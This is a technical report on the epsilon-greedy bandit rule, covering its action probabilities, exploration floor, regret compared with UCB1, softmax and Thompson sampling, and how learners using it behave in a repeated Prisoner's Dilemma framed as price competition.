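# Epsilon-greedy exploration: the selection rule, its exploration floor, and what happens when several learners use it

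## Bandit problems, repeated games and how learners are judged

Epsilon-greedy exploration is a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options whose payoffs are unknown. The method usually takes the option with the best average payoff so far and occasionally picks one at random. Statisticians first studied the bandit problem with medical trials in mind. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists later uses in advertising, recommendation, pricing and network routing. In some of these uses, especially pricing, one learner's payoff depends on what other learners are doing at the same time, and the problem becomes a repeated game.

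### One learner

Suppose a clinic treats patients one at a time with one of two drugs. Drug A cures 90 per cent of the patients who take it and drug B cures 60 per cent, but nobody at the clinic knows either figure. These figures come from the first test problem in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). Each patient is a round, each drug is an arm, and the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. In general there are K arms, and arm a gives random rewards with a fixed mean μ(a). The learner observes only the reward of the arm it chose, so the clinic never finds out how a patient who took B would have done on A. An investor who buys one stock each morning has an easier task, since the evening prices show how all the other stocks did.

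The name "bandit problem" comes from an imaginary slot machine with several arms. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) compares ordinary one-armed slot machines to human bandits because they are as effective at taking people's money.

The learner can calculate the empirical mean of each arm, which is the average of the rewards it has received from that arm so far. The arm with the highest estimate is the greedy action. Taking it is called exploitation, and trying another arm to improve its estimate is called exploration. A clinic that tries each drug once and then always exploits can get stuck on the worse drug after two patients. With probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the first patient on A stays ill and the first patient on B recovers. A's empirical mean is then 0, while B's stays above 0 however many later patients B fails to cure, so the clinic never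 tries A again. Exploration prevents this, but each exploratory round on the worse drug produces 0.3 fewer cures on average.

That 0.3 is the gap of arm B: the best mean, μ*, minus the arm's own mean. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always playing the best arm. After T rounds it equals the sum, over all arms, of the gap multiplied by the expected number of plays:

R(T) = Σ Δ(a) × E[plays of a in T rounds], where Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a).

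If 100 of the first 1,000 patients take drug B, the regret is 30 cures. Regret is calculated from the true means, so a lucky run of recoveries on B does not reduce it. Learners are usually judged by how their regret grows with T. The average loss per round stays constant if regret is proportional to T and shrinks to zero if regret is sublinear.

Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically. Their theorem needs a condition, because a clinic that prescribes A to everybody without looking at the results has no regret at all in this example. As Slivkins observes, a lower bound that holds on every problem has to exclude such rules. Lai and Robbins therefore consider only rules whose regret, for every possible set of means, eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. For such a rule, whenever the arms are not all equally good,

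lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δ(a) / I(a), summed over the arms with a positive gap.

Here I(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm a and those of the best arm: the average amount of evidence that one reward from a provides against the hypothesis that a is really as good as the best. For an arm that pays 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise,

I = θ ln(θ/μ*) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − μ*)).

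Drug B has θ = 0.6, and μ* is 0.9, so I ≈ 0.311. In the long run, about 3.2 ln T patients must therefore take the worse drug, which means about 0.96 ln T fewer cures. That is about 22 patients among the first thousand and 44 among the first million. The theorem concerns the limit, so these numbers indicate the scale and are not bounds for any particular T.

The proof compares the clinic with an imaginary one where B is very slightly better than A. In the imaginary clinic, a rule that meets the condition must prescribe B to nearly everyone. The two clinics differ only in the results of patients on B. If the rule prescribed B too rarely in the real clinic, there would be too little evidence to distinguish the two, and the rule would underuse B in the imaginary clinic too often to meet the condition. Each patient on B contributes about I of evidence and the total must reach about ln T, so the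 number of patients on B must reach about ln T / I.

Logarithmic regret is also attainable. Lai and Robbins constructed rules that match their own bound in the limit, and Auer and colleagues showed that much simpler rules achieve logarithmic regret at every T. One of these, UCB1, adds to each arm's empirical mean a bonus that shrinks as the arm is played more, then chooses the arm with the highest total. For the clinic, their theorem limits UCB1's regret to at most about 185 cures after 1,000 patients and 370 after a million. The bound is weak for 1,000 patients, since prescribing B to everybody would lose only 300 cures, but it is much stronger for a million, where prescribing B to everybody would lose 300,000.

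### Several learners and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a bandit problem, the learner's actions do not affect the arms. In a repeated game, two or more learners choose actions simultaneously in every round, and each learner's reward depends on all the learners' choices. Sellers in an online marketplace are in this position, as are advertisers bidding against each other for the same space. The learners considered here observe only their own actions and rewards. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) study such learners in *The Illusion of Collusion*. These learners have no information about an opponent and no indication that a game is taking place, so the game looks to them like another bandit problem.

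Three terms from game theory describe what a fully informed player would do. A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own action. An action is strictly dominant if it earns more than every alternative, whatever the other players do.

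The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which dominance leads to a poor outcome for everyone. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Douglas and colleagues set the highest payoff to 1 and the lowest to 0, and write β for the payoff of mutual cooperation and γ for that of mutual defection, with 1 > β > γ > 0. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, a player's own payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
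|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 1 | 0.1 |

Defecting earns 1 against a cooperator and 0.1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 0.9 and 0 respectively. Defecting therefore earns 0.1 more in both cases, which makes it strictly dominant. The same is true if the opponent randomizes: when the opponent cooperates with probability p, independently of the player's choice, cooperating earns 0.9p on average and defecting earns 0.9p + 0.1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it gives each player 0.1, while mutual cooperation would give each 0.9. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 0.5 per round, which is still less than mutual cooperation.

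In the pricing interpretation, the players are two competing sellers. Cooperating means charging a high price, and defecting means charging a low one. A seller does best by undercutting a high-priced rival, who then does worst, and two low-priced sellers make little money. If learners settle on high prices without any agreement between them, the outcome is seemingly collusive. The word "seemingly" matters legally because, as Douglas and colleagues point out, a finding of unlawful collusion in the United States often requires some evidence of intentional coordination, which learners that do not detect each other cannot provide.

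### Two kinds of estimate

How a learner turns its rewards into estimates will matter a good deal in such a game. An averaging learner uses the empirical mean, which gives every past reward the same weight. Suppose it has defected four times and received 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, so that its estimate for defection is 0.55. It defects a fifth time, against a defector, and receives 0.1. The new estimate is

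0.55 + (1/5) × (0.1 − 0.55) = 0.46,

which is just the average of the five rewards. This is an instance of a general form found in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh: the new estimate is the old one plus a step size times the difference between a target and the old estimate. For an averaging learner the target is the latest reward and the step size is 1/n at the nth play of the action.

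A Q-learner changes both parts. In the version that Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse, the step size is a constant, the learning rate α, and the target is the latest reward plus the discount factor δ times the learner's highest current estimate. The last term stands for the value of carrying on from the next round. Take α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, with current estimates of 1.2 for defection and 1.0 for cooperation. The learner defects and receives 0.1. The target is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.7, and the new estimate for defection is

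1.2 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 1.2) = 1.15.

These estimates include discounted future rewards, so they are on a different scale from the averages. With δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Both kinds of learner leave the estimate for the action not taken unchanged.

The more important difference is the step size. At its thousandth play of an action, an averaging learner moves its estimate by a thousandth of the distance to the new reward. A Q-learner with α = 0.1 still moves its estimate by a tenth of the distance to its target, and a reward from twenty plays ago keeps only about 12 per cent of the weight of the newest one. This helps the learner track payoffs that change over time, but adds noise to its estimates when payoffs are stable.

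Bandit guarantees require each arm's mean reward to stay the same regardless of what has happened before. This condition fails when rewards depend on another learner, because that learner's choices change as its estimates change. Banchio and Mantegazza note that Q-learning would converge on the best response to opponents whose strategies stayed fixed, but that convergence is not guaranteed when all the players are learning.

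### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Regret is harder to interpret in a game. Actions have no fixed mean rewards, so the usual definition compares the learner's total reward with what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. If two players cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 90 each, each has a regret of 10, because always defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 100. If they instead defect for 100 rounds and earn 10 each, each has zero regret, because always cooperating against those defections would have earned nothing. By this measure, the defecting pair learned better even though it earned less.

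In the running example, regret is exactly 0.1 times the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated. Any learner with sublinear regret against every opponent, including opponents that react to it, must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Slivkins gives Exp3 as an example of a bandit algorithm with this guarantee. He also shows that when two such algorithms play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, but that this does not hold for games in general. It does hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection strictly dominates cooperation. A guarantee that covers only arms with fixed means, like the one for UCB1, does not rule out lasting cooperation.

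Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the actions the learner took but the learner collects the rewards of different ones. The objection does not apply when the opponent ignores the learner. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of this, and the stock market as an example where the other side does react. For opponents that react, Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's total reward with what a fixed sequence of actions would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that sequence throughout.

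A learner can have zero ordinary regret and large policy regret. Suppose its opponent cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the learner's previous action. A learner that always defects earns 1 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the next 99, for a total of 10.9. Its ordinary regret is zero, but its policy regret is 79.1 because constant cooperation would have earned 90.

Policy regret is the more sensible measure here, but Arora and colleagues proved that no bandit algorithm can keep it sublinear against every opponent that reacts to the learner's actions. In their proof, the opponent picks an action that the learner has some positive probability p of taking first. If the learner takes it, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. The expected loss is then roughly pT, while a different first action would have led to no loss. Sublinear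 policy regret is possible when the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last few actions. For K arms, Arora and colleagues obtain a bound that grows as T^(2/3) by making the learner hold each action for a block of rounds. An opponent that is itself an averaging learner does not meet this condition, because its estimates give the first round as much weight as the latest.

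## The epsilon-greedy rule and the action probabilities it produces

Epsilon-greedy uses a random draw to keep a learner such as the clinic from getting stuck on the worse arm. The learner fixes an exploration rate ε between 0 and 1, keeps an estimate for each of the K arms, and in every round follows these steps:

1. Draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is above ε, play the greedy action.
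3. Otherwise, pick one of the K arms, each with probability 1/K, and play it.
4. Observe the reward and update the estimate of the arm just played.

*contextual* (2018), a paper on a bandit package for the programming language R, gives the algorithm in this form, with all estimates starting at zero. Step 4 also applies to exploratory rounds, so rewards from randomly chosen actions count as much as any others. The first three steps do not depend on how the learner forms its estimates. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the rule for any estimated reward function, and both averaging learners and Q-learners can use the rule.

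### From the rule to the probabilities

The learner can reach the greedy action in two ways. With probability 1 − ε it exploits, and then it plays the greedy action for certain. With probability ε it draws from all K arms, and the draw lands on the greedy action one time in K. Any other arm can come up only through the draw. If a single arm has the highest estimate, therefore,

P(greedy action) = (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 1/K = 1 − ε + ε/K,

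P(any other arm) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1/K = ε/K.

There are K − 1 other arms, so the total is 1 − ε + ε/K + (K − 1)ε/K = 1. Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, give the same two expressions. With ε = 0.1 they come to:

| | Greedy action | Each other arm | All other arms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| K = 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

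The second row applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A seller whose greedy action is to defect will still cooperate in one round out of twenty, on average.

The learner chooses a non-greedy action with probability ε(K − 1)/K, which is lower than the exploration rate ε because an exploratory draw can also land on the greedy arm. With two arms, half of all exploratory draws do. An observer who knows the learner's estimates can therefore tell that a non-greedy choice was exploratory, but cannot tell whether a greedy choice was. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, about 5 per cent of greedy plays (0.05/0.95) are exploratory.

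The smaller expression, ε/K, is the exploration floor, the lowest probability with which the rule can choose any arm in any round. It does not depend on past rewards or the number of rounds played.

### Ties

The formulas assume that one arm is strictly ahead. If two of ten arms tied for the lead and each received 0.91, the probabilities would add up to 1.90, so the learner needs a rule for breaking ties. If it picks at random among m leading arms, each of them has probability (1 − ε)/m + ε/K, which is 0.46 for two leaders out of ten. If it always picks the leader listed first, that arm has probability 0.91 and the other leader has 0.01. Under both rules, every arm has a probability of at least ε/K.

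Ties are common at the start, when all estimates are equal, and can last for a few rounds. Douglas and colleagues give an untried action an estimate of 0. A seller that begins by cooperating with a defector earns 0, so its two estimates are still equal after the first round. If it breaks ties at random, it cooperates in the next round with probability 0.5. If it breaks ties by choosing the first action in its list, and that action is cooperation, the probability is 0.95.

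### A variant and a clash of notation

In one variant of the rule, the learner explores only among the non-greedy arms. The greedy arm then has probability 1 − ε, and each other arm has ε/(K − 1). With ten arms and ε = 0.1, these probabilities differ only slightly from the standard rule's, at 0.9 and about 0.011 instead of 0.91 and 0.01. With two arms, the probability of the non-greedy arm doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, which is what the standard rule gives at ε = 0.2. Once ε exceeds (K − 1)/K, the greedy arm becomes the least likely, and at ε = 1 the learner never plays it.

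Verbal descriptions of the rule can be ambiguous between the two versions. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), for instance, has the learner "play a random arm with probability ε", which fits both. The formulas of Kuleshov and Precup and of Douglas and colleagues include all K arms in the random draw. So does the proof by Auer and colleagues, where each arm has a probability of ε/K of being chosen through exploration.

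The symbol ε can mean two things, sometimes within one paper. Douglas and colleagues define a class of "persistently random" learners, whose probability of taking any action never falls below some positive number, which they call ε. A few lines later they give the epsilon-greedy rule as an example, but there ε is the exploration rate, and the floor is ε divided by the number of actions. With two actions, an exploration rate of 0.1 gives a floor of 0.05, and a floor of 0.1 requires an exploration rate of 0.2. With ten actions, a floor of 0.1 would give every action a probability of exactly 0.1, so the learner could not favor any of them. In this report, ε always means the exploration rate.

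A related mistake is to read the algorithm's two branches as the final probabilities. Douglas and colleagues list the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and then every action with probability ε/K. The code in *contextual* likewise contains 1 − ε for the greedy branch and ε/K for the random one. The random branch can also select the greedy action, so that action's total probability is 1 − ε + ε/K. With two arms and ε = 0.1, using 1 − ε alone gives probabilities that add to 0.95 instead of 1.

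### Where the rule came from

The idea of forcing a learner to sample an option that looks worse is older than epsilon-greedy. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) asked how to divide a series of draws between two populations, such as coins that pay a dollar for heads, to earn the most. He first examined a rule that stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails. Because this rule uses only the latest toss, it never settles on the better coin, and in the long run it can earn as much as 17.2 cents less per toss than always tossing the better coin.

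Robbins's solution fixes two lists of rounds before the experiment starts. The experimenter must draw from population A in rounds on the first list and from population B in rounds on the second. In all other rounds, the experimenter draws from the population with the higher average so far, or from B if the averages are equal. The lists must not overlap, and each must go on forever but grow sparser, so that the share of forced rounds approaches zero. For example, A's list could be the square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and B's list the numbers one above each square (2, 5, 10, 17, ...). These lists force 19 of the first 100 draws but only 199 of the first 10,000. Robbins showed that with probability 1 the average reward approaches the higher of the two means.

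Like epsilon-greedy, Robbins's scheme combines choices of the higher empirical mean with forced draws that ignore it. It has no exploration rate, and the lists and past results fully determine the next draw. It therefore has no exploration floor, although it samples both populations infinitely often. *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (2023) describes a later, related method that keeps a counter for each arm, forces a pull when the counter reaches a threshold, and then resets the counter to zero. The timing of its forced pulls depends on which arms the learner has played, whereas epsilon-greedy decides at random when to explore, regardless of the learner's history.

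The first use of epsilon-greedy is uncertain. One candidate is Chris Watkins's 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, which introduced Q-learning, but the idea is so simple that somebody may well have used it earlier. In 2002, Auer and colleagues called the rule simple and well known, and referred readers to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning. Later papers on bandits commonly cite the same book for the rule, which shows that researchers learned it there.

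### Only the ranking matters

The estimates affect the action probabilities only by determining which arm ranks first. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same probabilities as 0.501 and 0.500. If the second pair changes to 0.499 and 0.500, the ranking flips, and 1 − ε of the probability moves from the first arm to the second.

In the previous section, the averaging learner's fifth reward lowered its estimate for defection from 0.55 to 0.46. Suppose its estimate for cooperation stays at 0.50 and ε = 0.1. The drop of 0.09 then lowers its probability of defecting from 0.95 to 0.05. If the estimate for cooperation were 0.40 instead, the same reward would not change the learner's behaviour.

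For a single learner with fixed arms, such jumps are mostly harmless because they happen when two estimates are close, and if the estimates are accurate, the two arms are about equally good. In a game, though, a jump by one player immediately changes the average rewards of the other player's actions.

The size of the gaps between estimates also has no effect on exploration. Suppose ten drugs have estimated cure rates of 90 per cent for the best, 89 per cent for the second and 5 per cent for the last. With ε = 0.1, the second and the last each go to one patient in a hundred. A doctor would surely want to know more about the drug with 89 per cent and has little reason to keep testing the one with 5 per cent. The amount of evidence has no effect either. A drug tried on two patients is as likely to be chosen as one tried on two thousand, as long as neither has the highest estimate.

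Auer and colleagues saw some effect of this in simulations of a version in which ε shrinks over time. With ε tuned to each problem, it nearly always did better than the rules based on confidence bounds. The clear exceptions were two of the four problems with ten arms. They attributed these to uniform exploration, which hurts performance when there are several inferior arms, especially if their values differ a lot. That explanation fits one exception, where the inferior arms had reward probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, but it fits the other less well, because all nine inferior arms there had a reward probability of 0.45. Uniform exploration is also not always a serious handicap. Kuleshov and Precup, who kept ε constant, found that epsilon-greedy and other simple heuristics beat theoretically better-founded algorithms in most of their tests.

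### Other rules with the same three estimates

Epsilon-greedy is easiest to tell apart from its rivals when all of them start from the same data. Suppose that a learner has played 100 rounds with three arms that pay 1 or 0:

| | Plays | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
| Arm B | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Arm C | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |

Suppose arm A has the highest estimated reward, arm B is close behind with only a third as many plays as A, and arm C appears far worse. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 plays A with probability 0.933 and is equally likely to play B or C, with probability 0.033 each.

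**Softmax**, or Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an arm depend on the size of its estimate. Kuleshov and Precup give the formula

P(a) = exp(estimate of a / τ) / Σ exp(estimate of b / τ), with the sum over all arms b.

The softmax temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the learner almost always plays the greedy action, and at very high temperatures it picks nearly uniformly. With τ = 0.1, the three probabilities are 0.620, 0.376 and 0.004, so the learner tries B about ninety times as often as C. Softmax probabilities also change gradually as the estimates change. If the estimate for B rose from 0.55 to 0.61, just above A's, softmax would raise B's probability from 0.376 to 0.523, while epsilon-greedy would raise it from 0.033 to 0.933.

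A drawback of this sensitivity to size is that τ has to suit the scale of the rewards. If each success gave a reward of 10 instead of 1 and τ stayed at 0.1, softmax would play A with probability 0.993. Epsilon-greedy would behave as before, because the ranking of the actions would be the same.

**Upper confidence bound** rules involve no random draw. The bonus that UCB1 adds to an arm's estimate is

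√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of plays of that arm. The bonus is 0.39 for A and 0.68 for each of the others. The totals are 0.99 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.78 for C, so the learner plays B for certain. It prefers B to A because it knows less about B, and it passes over C, about which it knows equally little, because C's estimate is so low. The bonus of an arm that the learner neglects keeps growing with ln t, so C will get another turn eventually.

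**Thompson sampling** comes from a 1933 paper that *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* calls the very first on bandits. The learner describes its uncertainty about each arm by a probability distribution over the arm's true mean, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the arm with the highest draw. If it initially considers every success probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after 36 successes and 24 failures its distribution for A is a beta distribution with parameters 37 and 25, centred near 0.6 and fairly narrow. The distribution for B has parameters 12 and 10 and is wider. B's draw beats A's about a third of the time, so the learner plays A with probability roughly 0.66 and B with probability roughly 0.34. For C, with parameters 3 and 19, the probability is below one in ten thousand. These probabilities happen to be close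 to those for softmax, but if all three arms had ten times as many plays and the same success rates, Thompson sampling would favour A more strongly, while the softmax probabilities would not change.

**Explore-then-commit** explores for a preset number of rounds, either by taking the arms in turn or by drawing them uniformly, and from then on plays the arm with the highest empirical mean. The package described in *contextual* includes this rule as ε-first. If the learner is still exploring by uniform draws in round 101, each arm has probability 1/3, whatever the estimates. If exploration ended with round 100, the learner plays A in every later round because A's estimate is 0.05 higher than B's, even though that lead rests on only 20 plays of B.

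### Which rules keep a floor

An exploration floor requires the action probabilities to stay above one fixed positive number, however long the learner plays and whatever it observes, so it is not enough for them to be positive in each round.

| Rule | A | B | C | Fixed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | ε/K, here 0.033 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.376 | 0.004 | only if the estimates are bounded, here about 0.00002 |
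| UCB1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Thompson sampling | 0.66 | 0.34 | below 0.0001 | none |
| Explore-then-commit, after exploring | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Softmax at a fixed temperature has an exploration floor only if the estimates are bounded. If all estimates lie between 0 and 1, an arm is least likely to be chosen when its own estimate is 0 and all the others are 1. Its probability is then 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(1/τ)), or about 1 in 44,000 for three arms and τ = 0.1. This floor is more than a thousand times lower than that of epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling gives every arm some chance in every round, but an inferior arm's chance tends to zero as evidence against it builds up.

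Epsilon-greedy loses its floor if the exploration rate declines towards zero. The formulas still hold in each round with that round's ε, but the smaller probability, ε/K, shrinks with ε. Auer and colleagues let ε fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. Douglas and colleagues study a much faster decline, in which the learner multiplies ε by a constant below 1 after every round. If ε starts at 1 and the constant is 0.99, a learner with two arms plays the non-greedy arm with probability about 0.18 after 100 rounds and about 0.00002 after 1,000. They call such learners greedy in the limit. The decline in ε affects both how much a single learner loses and whether two learners can settle on cooperation.

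## What constant exploration costs a single learner

A learner with a constant exploration rate keeps drawing arms at random long after the draws have stopped teaching it anything. Suppose it always ranks the best arm first. It still plays each other arm with probability ε/K and loses that arm's gap each time, so its expected loss per round is

(ε/K) × Σ Δ(a) = ε × (average gap over all K arms).

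The average gap includes the best arm, whose gap is zero, because an exploratory draw can select it. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other nine give the same reward with probability 0.6. The average gap is 9 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.27, so with ε = 0.1 exploration reduces the learner's expected reward by 0.027 per round. The total expected loss is 2,700 after 100,000 rounds and 27,000 after a million.

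Ranking errors can only add to these figures, since the exploration floor applies whatever the estimates are, but they do not add much. A solution sheet from the University of Mannheim proves that under a constant ε, the expected number of rounds in which a worse arm ranks first stays finite however long the learner plays. Regret divided by T therefore approaches (ε/K) × Σ Δ(a).

For UCB1, Auer and colleagues proved that regret after T rounds is at most

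8 × Σ (ln T / Δ(a)) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ(a), with both sums over the inferior arms.

For the same ten arms, UCB1's average loss is at most about 2,775 after 100,000 rounds and 3,327 after a million. Epsilon-greedy loses at least 2,700 in the first 100,000 rounds, and its loss grows tenfold by the millionth, while the bound for UCB1 rises by a fifth. By Lai and Robbins's formula, the unavoidable loss is only about 100 after 100,000 rounds and 120 after a million.

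Regret also grows linearly in simulations. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) ran epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 on two arms whose success probabilities they drew uniformly between 0.01 and 0.99. Average regret rose from 23.4 after 1,200 rounds to 56.1 after 3,200, an increase of 0.0164 per round. The two success probabilities differ by 0.327 on average, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.1 × 0.327 / 2 = 0.0163 per round.

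A smaller ε makes the regret line flatter but slows learning, because each arm gets a random draw only once every K/ε rounds on average. With ten arms, that is every 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 and every 1,000 at ε = 0.01. Regret is also linear at ε = 0, as *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out, because the learner can get stuck on a worse arm. In the clinic, the 6 per cent chance of getting stuck loses an average of 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 cures per patient in the long run, while exploring forever at ε = 0.1 loses 0.015.

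A permanent exploration floor helps when payoffs change, but it helps a learner that averages its past rewards less than one might expect, because new rewards change a long-run average slowly. According to *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025), a single change in the means can make worst-case regret at least T/8 for every constant ε.

### A rate that falls as 1/n

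The obvious remedy is to explore less as the estimates improve. In *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, Kuleshov and Precup credit a 1998 paper with the first bounds for a decreasing ε, which grow as a power of ln T. Auer and colleagues then obtained ln T itself with the schedule

ε_n = min(1, cK/(d²n)),

where n is the round number, c is a positive constant, and d is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap.

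With c = 6 and d = 0.3, the ten-armed example has cK/d² ≈ 667. The learner chooses uniformly at random for about 667 rounds, and from then on its exploration rate is 667/n. It has fallen to 0.067 by round 10,000 and to 0.0067 by round 100,000. The initial phase costs 667 × 0.27 = 180. After it, exploration costs 180/n in round n, so the total up to round T is about

180 × (1 + ln(T/667)),

or 1,080 after 100,000 rounds and 1,500 after a million. Ranking errors add little here, since each arm already has about 67 samples at the end of the initial phase and the gap of 0.3 is then more than four standard errors wide.

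The constant rate loses less reward at first. After 10,000 rounds, exploration has reduced total reward by about 270 at ε = 0.1 and 670 under the schedule. The two losses don't become equal until around 33,000 rounds.

### Why the schedule gives logarithmic regret

The proof bounds the probability that the learner plays a given inferior arm j in round n. The random draw selects j with probability ε_n/K. Otherwise, the learner plays j only if j's empirical mean is at least as high as the best arm's. In that case, at least one of the two estimates is off by at least half the gap between the arms' true means. Auer and colleagues show that such errors become rare quickly enough for the bound to hold.

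The proof first bounds how often each arm is sampled. Greedy choices depend on past rewards in complicated ways, so the proof counts only random draws. With K arms and exploration probability ε_t in round t, arm j receives (1/K) × Σ ε_t random draws on average up to round n. Let x be half that number. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of bounded random quantities falls far from its expected value, implies that arm j has had x random draws or fewer with probability at most e^(−x/5).

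The next step concerns accuracy. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, the average of s rewards between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by Δ/2 or more, in a given direction, with probability at most e^(−sΔ²/2). The number of plays is itself random, so the proof adds up this bound over every possible count above x. Apart from rounding x to a whole number, the probability that one estimate is off by half the gap is then at most

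x e^(−x/5) + (2/Δ²) e^(−xΔ²/2).

The same bound covers the other estimate, so the total is twice this.

The schedule now determines x. Since ε_t is proportional to 1/t after the initial phase, the sum of the rates grows logarithmically, and

x ≈ (c/2d²) × (1 + ln(n/n₀)), where n₀ = cK/d².

Putting a logarithm into a negative exponential gives a negative power of n. The first term falls like n^(−c/10d²), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the second falls at least as fast as n^(−c/4), because Δ is at least d. If both exponents are below −1, both terms shrink faster than 1/n. The remaining term is the probability of the random draw, ε_n/K = c/(d²n). Summing 1/n over rounds up to T gives about ln T, so regret grows logarithmically.

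The published exponents, c/(5d²) and c/2, are twice as large as they should be because the proof omits a factor of one half when it adds up the rates after the initial phase. With the factor restored, the theorem's conclusion still holds, but c must be above 10 to cover every possible d, rather than above 5 as Auer and colleagues suggest. In the example with c = 6 and d = 0.3, the corrected exponents are 6.7 and 1.5, so the argument still works. The theorem also states that the bound applies from round cK/d, but the proof needs cK/d², which is round 667 in the example instead of round 200.

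The result is stronger than the UCB1 theorem in one respect, because it bounds the chance of a bad choice in each late round, while the UCB1 theorem bounds only the total loss.

### The schedule depends on knowing the gap

This guarantee requires someone to supply d. If d is too large, the learner stops exploring too soon. For example, if the smallest gap is 0.05 but the learner uses d = 0.3 and c = 6, the second exponent, cΔ²/(4d²), is about 0.04, and the bound on the chance of a wrong ranking barely falls as n grows. If d is too small, the learner explores for too long. With d = 0.03 in the ten-armed example, it explores for 66,667 rounds and loses 18,000 in expected reward before making its first greedy choice. A learner that does not know the means will rarely know the smallest difference between them, and UCB1 does not need d.

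*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives matching upper and lower bounds on regret for the schedules ε_t = min(1, C/t^(1−α)). Regret grows as ln T for α = 0, as T^α for α between 0 and 1, and linearly for α = 1. The result has the same drawback, since C must be at least 120K and at least 16K divided by the square of the smallest gap. For the ten arms, the second condition is stricter and requires C to be at least about 1,778.

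Even a correct d can lead to unnecessary regret when gaps differ. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* calls the bound's dependence on d suboptimal. Suppose the smallest gap is 0.1 and another arm has a gap of 0.8. The schedule explores both arms equally often, at a rate set by the smaller gap. With c = 6, the worse arm contributes about 6 × 0.8 / 0.1² = 480 times ln T to regret. In the UCB1 bound, the same arm contributes 8/0.8 = 10 times ln T.

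With a constant ε, the learner never stops sampling bad arms. *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) uses five arms with mean rewards of 1.0, 0.8, −2, −3 and −4. At ε = 0.1, the learner loses 0.244 per round in the long run compared with always choosing the best arm. The three arms with negative means account for 0.24 of that loss, even though a handful of samples would be enough to rule them out.

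### Performance with and without tuning

Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven sets of arms with rewards of 1 or 0, three with two arms and four with ten. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. They compared the schedule with UCB2, a refinement of UCB1 with a smaller constant in its bound, and UCB1-Tuned, which adjusts the bonus to the observed variance of each arm's rewards.

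Epsilon-greedy's lead on most of these problems depended on knowing the true gap, which Auer and colleagues used as d, and on a separate search for a good c on each problem, since no single value worked reasonably well on all of them. When c was wrong, performance deteriorated rapidly on every problem except the one with a best arm at 0.9 and nine others at 0.8. Too small a value led to linear regret, and too large a value led to logarithmic regret with a large constant. UCB1-Tuned did about as well as well-tuned epsilon-greedy in most cases without needing the gap or a search, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it. This makes UCB1-Tuned more useful on an unfamiliar problem.

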